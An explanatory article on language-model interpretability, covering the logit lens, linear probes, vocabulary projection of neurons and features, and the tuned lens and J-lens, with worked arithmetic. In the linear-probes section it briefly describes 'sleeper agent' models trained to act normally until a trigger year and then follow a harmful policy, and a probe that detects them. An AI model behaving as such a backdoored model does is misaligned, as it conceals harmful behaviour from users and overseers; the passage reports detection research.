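# Reading a language model's hidden states as words: the logit lens and its successors

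## How a language model turns an internal vector into word scores

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Between input and output, it does arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, have built methods for turning these vectors into words. The model's last step turns a vector into a score for every word or word fragment the model can write. The oldest method, the logit lens, applies that step to vectors from the model's middle layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

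### From text to hidden states

Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the pieces that the model reads and writes as single units. Many tokens are whole words, but the tokenizer may split a rarer word such as "photoperiodism" into several (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Developers fix this list in advance, and the model can write any other text only by combining tokens from it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, has about 128,000.

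Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2 and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the simplest design, in which the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

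The vectors, one per token position, then pass through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2, 126 in Llama 3.1 405B). The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Researchers also call it an activation, or the residual stream at that point.

A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

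Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term, $\text{Attn}_\ell$, brings in information from other positions, which in these models can only be those of earlier tokens. The term $\text{MLP}_\ell$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts rescale their input, which the formula leaves out. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that any hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added at that position.

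In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their account of the architecture on this running sum. They noted that information added by one layer stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, and that the individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. If one rotated the whole space of hidden states, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes more sense to look for any readable content in directions, which generally involve many of the numbers at once, than to ask what the 712th number stands for.

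A hidden state also represents different things at different layers. In the early layers, it represents little more than the current token. In the later layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin, it usually represents the next token, because that is what the model has to predict.

### The last step

Suppose the final layer has done its work and the model must now choose a continuation. It takes the hidden state at the last position and normalises it. The usual operation, layer normalisation, computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the numbers in the vector, subtracts the one and divides by the other, and then applies a gain $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ that the model learned in training:

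$$\text{norm}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ discards the overall size of the vector, so doubling every number in $h$ would not change the result.

Next comes the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. It has one row per token, and each row is as long as the hidden state. Multiplying the normalised state by this matrix means taking its inner product with every row in turn, that is, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The inner product for a token is that token's logit:

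$$z_v = u_v \cdot \text{norm}(h)$$

where $u_v$ is the row for token $v$. The more closely the state points in the direction of a row, the higher the logit, other things being equal. Many models reuse the embedding matrix for this purpose, so that the same numbers serve for looking a token up and for scoring it. GPT-2 is one of them. The first Llama models keep two separate matrices.

Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

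$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose a model has four numbers per hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary, and its final hidden state is (5, 1, 5, 1). The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so with a gain of 1 and no offset the state normalises to (1, −1, 1, −1). Each token's score is the dot product of this normalised vector with the token's row in the unembedding matrix.

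| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (2, −1, 1, 0) | 4 | 86.7% |
| 6 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 11.7% |
| spider | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1.6% |

Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also keeps the tokens in the same order, so the logits are enough to show which tokens score best.

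The program that runs the model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

### Why the middle layers are a different matter

A researcher can also apply the last step to a hidden state from layer 20, because the vector has the right length. This produces a full list of logits, but they may not be meaningful, because training prepares only final-layer states for this step.

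During training, the model assigns a probability to each next token in real text. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. That probability comes from the final layer's state. Training also adjusts the middle layers, but only to make what they add useful to later layers. A middle layer could therefore store its results in a form that later layers can use but that the unembedding matrix would turn into nonsense, without increasing the loss.

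In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) at Meta wanted a model that could save time by predicting from an early layer and skipping the rest. Ordinary training does not fit the unembedding matrix to earlier layers, so they added loss terms that also scored predictions made from those layers. Applying these terms to every layer throughout training slowed the training and made the final layer less accurate, so they applied them to only some layers at a time. Standard training includes no such terms, so whether the unembedding matrix gives meaningful word scores for a standard model's middle layers has to be tested, and the result may hold at one depth and fail at another.

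### Linear probes

There is an older way to read a hidden state, and it does not use the model's vocabulary at all. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to detect one chosen property. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in work published in 2017, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats as an influential early example. The researcher collects hidden states from texts with the property and texts without it, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

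$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for one group and low for the other. After that, reading a new hidden state takes a single inner product. The form should look familiar. A row of the unembedding matrix is also a direction that yields a score by an inner product, except that next-token training chose the direction instead of a researcher with labelled examples.

Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt (such as the year 2024 instead of 2023) and then to follow a harmful policy. To get a direction, the researchers took short exchanges that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, averaged its hidden states where the answer was "yes", and subtracted the average where the answer was "no". These examples didn't have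 to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The score along this direction still separated triggered inputs from normal ones at over 99%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues argued, however, that this worked because the two kinds of hidden state lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction a probe finds is one of these, and the model's later layers may not use it.

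A probe's high score shows that a linear classifier can extract information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a result that an early layer needed can remain in the sum long after the last layer that had any use for it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property. Common words, for instance, differ from rare ones in their typical parts of speech, so a probe for parts of speech might be detecting word frequency. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) tested directly whether probes can recover information a model doesn't need, by comparing models trained on tasks that required a given linguistic property with models trained on tasks that did not. The probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

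A probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Belinkov, cites a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and comparing its accuracy with the accuracy on the real labels. If the gap is small, the accuracy on the real labels may owe more to the probe than to the hidden state. A probe can pass this check and still rely on information that the network doesn't use.

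A failed linear readout is also hard to interpret, because information can be present in a hidden state without being linearly readable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. If removing the information changes the answer, the information probably mattered. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

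### A word that the model does not write

The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose experiments are mostly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model correctly continues with "8".

To get from the prompt to the answer, a person would reason that the animal that spins webs is a spider, and that a spider has eight legs. "Spider" is an intermediate concept, meaning something that a model must work out to reach the answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

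The answer alone does not prove that the model took this route. Plenty of text about spiders mentions webs, legs and the number eight close together, and a model could in principle have learned to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8". Both routes produce the same output. (There is evidence for the longer one, since exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes the answer to "6".)

If the model does work out "spider", the word has to be somewhere in the hidden states. If each of the prompt's eleven words is one token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B produces 1,386 hidden states while processing the prompt, or about 22.7 million numbers. The final state at the last position is an unpromising place to look, because it should give "8" the highest score, and "spider" would be a poor continuation of the sentence. The middle layers are more likely, particularly at "webs" and the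 position after it, where attention can combine information from the earlier words.

A probe for "spider" might well find the concept in the model's intermediate vectors. But someone would first have to suspect that the concept was "spider", gather examples and train the probe, so this method can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. Using the unembedding matrix requires no such guess, because it has a row for every token in the vocabulary and scores them all at once. However, the matrix was made for the final layer, and any representation of "spider" would be in an earlier one, so it is unclear whether the matrix can be used to read the word there.

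## Scoring every vocabulary item against a hidden state

In 2020, nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's last step to its middle layers, and many of the resulting words made sense. The procedure, the logit lens, has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position.
2. Normalise it, as the model would normalise a final-layer state.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a logit.
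4. Sort the tokens by logit.

In symbols, the first three steps are

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

A lens is any method that turns a hidden state into scores over vocabulary items, and the sorted list is its readout. For the logit lens, the vocabulary items are the model's tokens. The method needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per hidden state, so researchers usually apply it to every layer and position at once. They then draw a grid of layers against positions, where each cell shows the top token and is coloured by one number, such as the token's probability or rank (*PatchLens*, 2026).

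### What the first readouts looked like

The original experiment used the largest GPT-2 model and part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved and often settled on the model's final choice long before the last layer. Some of the wrong guesses were sensible. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at first and a comma at the last layer, where the real text had "billion". After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive".

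The top token shows only part of the scores, so *interpreting GPT* also tracked how the model's final prediction ranked in earlier layers. In most cases, that token ranked near the top by the middle of the network. One exception was the second "plasma" in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, in a form or place that these readouts did not show.

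The post also reported that the current token almost never appeared in the readouts, even one layer after the model had looked it up. At first, nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately and then works only on predictions. Readers suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output, and the loss of the input then looked much smaller. Many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,000, which is high but not high enough to appear in a top-ten list.

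Training doesn't require hidden states to be readable this way, but the post gave two reasons why the method might still work. Each layer adds to the hidden state, which makes it easy to leave the existing coordinates unchanged, and training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason is a guarantee, and a model that rotated its states at every layer would produce gibberish under the lens. The post also warned that hidden states probably contain information that no list of tokens would reveal.

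The first worry proved justified. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues reported that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They attributed this partly to a mismatch between the layers' coordinates. A reader also pointed out in the post's comments that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before.

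### A probe for every token

Each row of the unembedding matrix works like a linear probe that needs no separate training and is already labeled with a vocabulary item. GPT-2's vocabulary gives it 50,257 of these probes.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, applies both these ready-made probes and trained ones to the same hidden states. At each layer, it takes the logit of the correct answer and subtracts the highest logit of any other token, so the result is positive when the correct answer scores highest. This needs no training, but it does need a token to represent the correct answer. That token is easy to choose for yes/no questions, and for open-ended ones the study uses the first content token of the reference answer. The study also trains a probe at each layer to predict whether the model's answer will be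 correct, which requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

The unembedding matrix has no equivalent of that second probe. Training shaped its row for the token "correct" to predict where that word comes next in a text, so a high score for it would not mean that the model is about to get the question right. Similarly, the row for "spider" is the direction that makes the model write "spider", and a probe trained on passages about spiders might find a different direction that detects the subject more accurately.

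Unlike a trained probe, a token's unembedding row has a known connection to the output. At the final layer, moving the normalised state along the row raises the token's logit by definition. The connection is looser at a middle layer because later layers still process the state, and a high score there doesn't show that they use the information. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), classes the logit lens as correlational.

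### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows spider (2, 0), eight (0, 2) and the (1, 1). A middle layer produces the state $h$ = (1, 3). Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the scores are

- spider: 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2
- eight: 0 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 6
- the: 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4

so "eight" wins and "spider" comes last.

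Dividing the state by its length, $\sqrt{10}$ or about 3.16, shrinks every score by the same factor, so the order can't change. But the probability of "eight" falls from 87% to 55%. A readout's order is therefore more robust than its percentages.

Other parts of the last step can change the order. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time while keeping the same state.

| Version | spider | eight | the | Top token |
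|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 2 | 6 | 4 | eight |
| State divided by its length | 0.63 | 1.90 | 1.26 | eight |
| Gain of (4, 1) applied to the state | 8 | 6 | 7 | spider |
| State divided by its length, then offset of (1, 0) added | 2.63 | 1.90 | 2.26 | spider |
| Row for "the" doubled to (2, 2) | 2 | 6 | 8 | the |

The learned gain stretches some coordinates more than others, which favours tokens whose rows rely on the stretched ones. The offset gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of the state. It also makes the state's size matter, because a larger state outweighs a fixed bonus. Adding the same offset to the undivided state would give 4, 6 and 5, with "eight" still on top. A long row produces large scores, whether positive or negative. Doubling the row for "the" puts that token first, even though the row is no closer to the state's direction. Cosine similarity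 removes this effect by dividing each score by the lengths of both vectors.

Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the state's numbers. Here the mean is 2, and subtracting it lowers all three scores by the same amount, 4, because each row adds up to 2. In a real model, the rows have different sums, so the subtraction can change the order of the tokens. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips this step.

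All of this fits in one formula. If $\sigma$ is the number that normalisation divides by, $\gamma$ the gain and $\beta$ the offset, then

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, d_v \cdot h + u_v \cdot \beta$$

where $d_v$ is the token's row $u_v$ multiplied by the gain, coordinate by coordinate, with the mean of the result subtracted from each of its numbers. The vector $d_v$ is the token's word direction. Apart from the offset term, a token's score is the inner product of its word direction with the raw hidden state, up to a factor that all tokens share.

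Published versions of the logit lens differ in how they normalise the hidden state. The original post normalised its states but left out the learned gain. Barez and colleagues give a formula without normalisation, whereas *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies the model's own normalisation to any state that hasn't already been through it. Two papers reporting logit-lens results can therefore rank the tokens differently for the same hidden state.

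### Three ways to read the scores

Researchers usually read the scores as a ranked list of tokens. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a study of multilingual models in which English was prominent in the middle layers even though the task was in another language. They take this as confirmation that the models reason through English, but the readouts alone show only that English tokens score highest in those layers. Looking further down the list is often useful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model is given the sequence A B C A B, and the correct next token, C, enters the top 20 at layer 6 but reaches first place only at the end.

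A researcher with a specific question can ignore the list and track the score of one chosen item. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tracks the correct character count to find the layer at which a model that had the right answer starts to suppress it. The list is poorly suited to this because other answers end up ranked above the correct one. Tracking a word can also require combining several scores, since "yes", "Yes" and " yes" with a leading space are separate tokens. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tests whether models detect concepts that researchers insert into their hidden states, adds up the probabilities of all such variants of "yes" and "no" at each layer. For Qwen, a family of Chinese models, it also includes the Chinese equivalents.

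The same variants clutter a ranked list. Tokens with similar meanings or spellings tend to have similar rows, so a state that scores high on one scores high on the others, and the top ten tokens may represent only two or three ideas. Some overlap is unavoidable because GPT-2 has 50,257 rows in a space of 1,600 dimensions. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses the unembedding matrix directly and points out that the matrix's effective rank limits the number of independent directions for selecting tokens.

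A sparse non-negative decomposition deals with this by asking which few word directions, added together, would rebuild the state:

$$h \approx \sum_{v \in S} c_v\, d_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of items, $k$ is the largest number allowed, and $c_v$ is the weight of each.

In the two-dimensional example, the rows can serve as word directions. The top two tokens on the ranked list are "eight" and "the". A decomposition can also start with "eight", using the weight that accounts for as much of the state as possible, which is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (0, 2) from (1, 3) leaves (1, 0), and the tokens are then scored again against this remainder. "The" falls from 4 to 1 because most of its score came from the direction it shares with "eight". "Spider" still scores 2, so it comes next, with a weight of 0.5, which leaves no remainder. The decomposition therefore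 lists "eight" and "spider", although "spider" was last in the ranking.

Banning negative weights keeps the result readable. Without the ban, the state could also be written as three times "the" minus one "spider", and a negative amount of "spider" is hard to interpret. The answer still isn't unique. One "eight" plus one "the" also rebuilds (1, 3) exactly, so the result depends on the order in which the method picks items. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses all three kinds of reading, acknowledges that a state has many decompositions because there are more word directions than dimensions. It picks one with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds directions step by step, and usually allows at most 25 directions, its estimate of how many are meaningfully active at once. In a real model, such a short list rebuilds only part of the state.

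### Labels for neurons, weights and learned features

The same scoring works on any vector with the same length as a hidden state, including any vector that the model adds to the hidden state. In vocabulary projection, researchers score such an added vector against the vocabulary and use the top tokens as its label.

Neurons are a natural place to try it. The small network in each layer, the MLP, produces its output as a weighted sum:

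$$\text{MLP}_\ell = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ has the same vector $v_i$ for every text, but the number $m_i$ depends on how strongly the neuron responds to the current text. A positive $m_i$ scales all the scores equally, as the length of a state does, so the neuron's token ranking is fixed and we can compute it without running the model.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 such vectors from a small GPT-2. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept, but they also assigned 16% of the tokens from random vectors, so people may be imagining a good part of what they see in these lists. The ratio was higher for concepts of meaning, as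 opposed to grammar, at about 25% to 4%. Geva and colleagues also used the labels to pick ten vectors, and increasing the weights of those vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to whole weight matrices, including those of the attention layers. An attention matrix relates two positions in a text, so they multiplied it by the embedding matrix on both sides. This gives a score to each pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion scores for GPT-2. Depending on the matrix, a high score means that one token directs attention to another, or that attending to one token leads the layer to promote the other. They also projected the changes in GPT-2's weights after further training on movie reviews, and got words that express opinions about films.

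Most recent work of this kind labels features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, initially unlabeled. Researchers can label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. Projecting the feature onto the vocabulary takes much less computation, since it requires only one matrix multiplication.

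Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary shows what the feature promotes, but doesn't directly show what activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from projections with labels from activating texts for 100 features of Google's Gemma 2 whose labels had passed earlier tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, they described different aspects of the feature, or one was a more general version of the other. One feature, for example, responds to sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war". Across the models the researchers tested, projection labels were better at predicting what happens when a feature is amplified, and labels from activating texts were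 better at predicting what activates it.

A projection label can also misdescribe the token scores it is based on. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin searched GPT-2's features for ones that promote boys' names more than girls' names, and feature 2896 stood out. The feature had something to do with gender, but "boys' names" would have been a misleading label. Common boys' names were not its top tokens, titles such as "Mr" scored high, and words associated with women scored lowest. In the texts they looked at, it often responded to punctuation after "he" or "his".

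Projection only partly shows what a feature promotes, because it measures a vector's direct effect on the final scores and omits what later layers add in response to the vector. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) amplified features in four small models and compared the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's predictions with the top 25 tokens from the projection. The overlap averaged 12.6% in GPT-2, or about three tokens out of 25, and between 6% and 8% in the other models. Random lists would overlap by about 0.05% in GPT-2, so the projected tokens are far from arbitrary, but most of them are not the ones the feature promotes most. Including the effects that pass through later layers raised the overlap to 15.2% in GPT-2 and to between 9% and 11% in the others.

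The absence of a readable label is also weak evidence that a unit has no specific function. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a model whose MLP units switch almost fully on or off, which makes it easy to check whether a unit responds to something specific. By that measure, 78% of the units did, but the logit lens assigned only 38.7% to a nameable category of words. Some of the shortfall comes from the lens, since a second one fitted to each layer helped raise the share to 65.3%, and some may come from using only seven categories. But one pattern that matched no token, spread over 21 units, responded to the boundaries between clauses and sentences and had a small but measurable effect on the model's predictions.

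## Carrying a hidden state to the output layer

The logit lens scores every hidden state as if it came from the final layer. This works only if a middle layer represents a word, such as "spider", along roughly the same direction as that word's row in the unembedding matrix. If the directions differ, a researcher can convert the state into the final layer's coordinates before scoring it. The successors of the logit lens all do this and differ mainly in how they find the conversion.

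### Why a middle layer may use other coordinates

A middle layer's results don't have to be in the output layer's coordinates, because later layers can still rotate, amplify and mix them, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues measured how far the coordinates drift across layers. For each layer, they computed the covariance of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The covariances became less similar as the layers got farther apart, and the final layer's covariance often differed sharply from those of the layers before it. In Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, two coordinates introduced at layer 4 had such large variance that they hid the gradual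 drift until the researchers removed them.

The logit lens also leaves out what the remaining layers would add. This matters mainly when these additions don't average out to zero. A model can come to rely on their average as a constant, and without it the lens gives some tokens too much probability whatever the text is about. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's token probabilities over many texts and compared them with the final layer's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

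### One formula for every lens

All the lenses in this section fit one formula:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(T h_\ell)$$

Here $T$ is the transport map, which carries a state from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the output layer. Each layer has its own map.

| Lens | Transported state | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h$ | None needed |
| Tuned lens | $Ah + b$ | Training to match the model's final predictions |
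| J-lens | $Jh$ | Averaging derivatives of the model's final states |

The logit lens is the case where $T$ is the identity, which leaves the state as it is. The other two need a square matrix per layer, which has 2.56 million entries for the largest GPT-2. Training a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead would take about 80 million entries per matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices needed more training and often predicted worse.

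The two-dimensional example shows what a transport map can change. The rows were spider (2, 0), eight (0, 2) and the (1, 1), and the middle layer's state was $h$ = (1, 3). The logit lens gave scores of 2, 6 and 4, so "eight" won. Now suppose that this layer stores on its second axis what the final layer expects on its first, and the other way round. The right transport map exchanges the two axes:

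$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (3, 1)$$

The scores become

- spider: 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6
- eight: 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2
- the: 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4

so "spider" wins. The logit lens had put it last only because it read the state in the wrong coordinates.

There is a second way to get these scores, which leaves the state alone and moves the rows:

$$u \cdot (Jh) = \sum_i \sum_j u_i\, J_{ij}\, h_j = (J^\top u) \cdot h$$

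The matrix $J^\top$, the transpose of $J$, is $J$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Both sides are the same double sum, grouped differently. On the left, the map carries the state forward to the output layer, where the token's row scores it. On the right, the transpose pulls the token's row back to the middle layer, where it scores the original state. In the example, the pulled-back rows are spider (0, 2), eight (2, 0) and the (1, 1), and their inner products with (1, 3) are again 6, 2 and 4. (This particular matrix equals its own transpose, but most don't, and using $J$ in place of $J^\top$ would then give the wrong directions.)

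Normalisation fits in as it did for the logit lens. If $d_v$ is a token's word direction at the final layer, its word direction at layer $\ell$ is $J_\ell^\top d_v$, and

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(J_\ell^\top d_v) \cdot h_\ell + u_v \cdot \beta$$

where $\sigma$ now comes from the transported state and is still the same for every token. Published definitions differ in small ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the word directions as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, without the normalisation's gain. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses word directions to pass information between models, includes the gain and then scales every direction to length 1. That removes the advantage of tokens with long directions, so the two versions can rank tokens differently.

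The forward form is practical for ranking a whole vocabulary, because storing GPT-2's pulled-back directions would take 80 million numbers per layer. The pulled-back form is better for following a single word, because that takes one inner product per state. It also gives researchers a direction in the middle layer that they can add to a state or remove from it.

Word directions can also carry a state between two middle layers. *J-CoT* (2026) expresses a state from one layer as a weighted combination of that layer's word directions, then rebuilds it at another layer using the same weights and that layer's directions for the same words. For example, the weight on the first layer's "spider" direction becomes the weight on the second layer's "spider" direction.

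### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues learn the transport map by training. Their map, which they call a translator, multiplies the state by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $b$. The matrix corrects for the change of coordinates, and the constant stands in for the average of what the remaining layers would have added. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A$ as the identity, and adjusts both parts to minimise

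$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}\right)\right]$$

Training minimizes the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction from the middle layer, while the model stays frozen. Each translator trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 65.5 million tokens in all.

The training target is the model's own prediction, not the token that actually follows in the text. This removes one of the problems with probes, since a translator can't lower its training loss by learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only slightly worse predictions. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned from it. On general text, they were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's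 predictions than translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

However, a translator can lower its loss by using anything in the hidden state that helps predict the output. If states that represent "spider" in questions about legs usually lead to "8", the translator can learn to map those states to a high score for "8". This is useful for finding the model's likely answer, but it can hide the intermediate concept, "spider".

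The constant $b$ causes a different problem. In the pulled-back form, the tuned lens's scores are

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[(A^\top d_v)\cdot h_\ell + d_v \cdot b\right] + u_v \cdot \beta$$

so $b$ gives each token a bonus that has nothing to do with the direction of the state. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, this bonus accounts for nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the two lenses' word directions are almost parallel there, and that their readouts become nearly identical once $b$ is gone. At those depths, then, the tuned lens predicts better mainly because it knows which tokens are common in the model's output.

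### The J-lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. They find the transport map by measuring how the model's final states respond to small changes in a middle-layer state.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the final state $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same or a later position $t'$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of their Jacobian is the rate at which number $i$ of the final state changes as number $j$ of the middle state changes. A small change $\delta$ to the middle state therefore changes the final state by approximately

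$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The effect reaches later positions through attention, but never earlier ones.

This matrix, $G_{t,t'}$ for short, depends on the text and on the two positions. The J-lens uses its average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \le t'}\,[\,G_{t,t'}\,]$$

The average runs over prompts, over source positions $t$, and over the present and all later positions $t'$. For the prompts, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions, so every layer's map averages about 8.3 million Jacobians. The algorithm never computes them one by one:

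1. Run the model on a sequence and store the hidden states of every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run a backward pass, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training. It shows how this sum depends on every number in every stored hidden state.
4. At each layer, average these derivatives over the source positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix for this sequence.
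5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every coordinate of the final state.
6. Average the matrices over all the sequences.

Adding up the positions in step 2 brings in the later positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code therefore sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum is a fixed multiple of the average, and normalisation removes the multiple. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, which tend to draw attention whatever they contain and have unusual hidden states.

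To use the J-lens, a researcher multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but here it multiplies the whole state. A full linear approximation of the remaining layers would have the form $J h + c$, where $c$ is a constant like the tuned lens's $b$, but the J-lens omits $c$. Its scores are therefore not predictions of the output, and the lens cannot favour a token merely because the model often writes it.

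### Why average over contexts

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both how a state generally makes the model more likely to say a word and how that prompt uses the concept the state represents. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger "spider" in the hidden state would probably make "8" more likely, because the prompt asks for a number of legs. Reading the state through this one Jacobian could therefore give "8" and miss "spider".

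Suppose that moving a state along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in each of four contexts. In each context it also raises the logit of one other word by 4: "8" in the first, "venom" in the second, "silk" in the third and "bite" in the fourth. "Spider" never has the largest increase in any one context, but its average increase across the four is 2, compared with 1 for each of the other four words.

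This depends on the other effects varying enough between contexts. An association that holds in most contexts will survive the averaging, and if a concept has opposite effects in different contexts, those effects may cancel out completely. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary of the theory, the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

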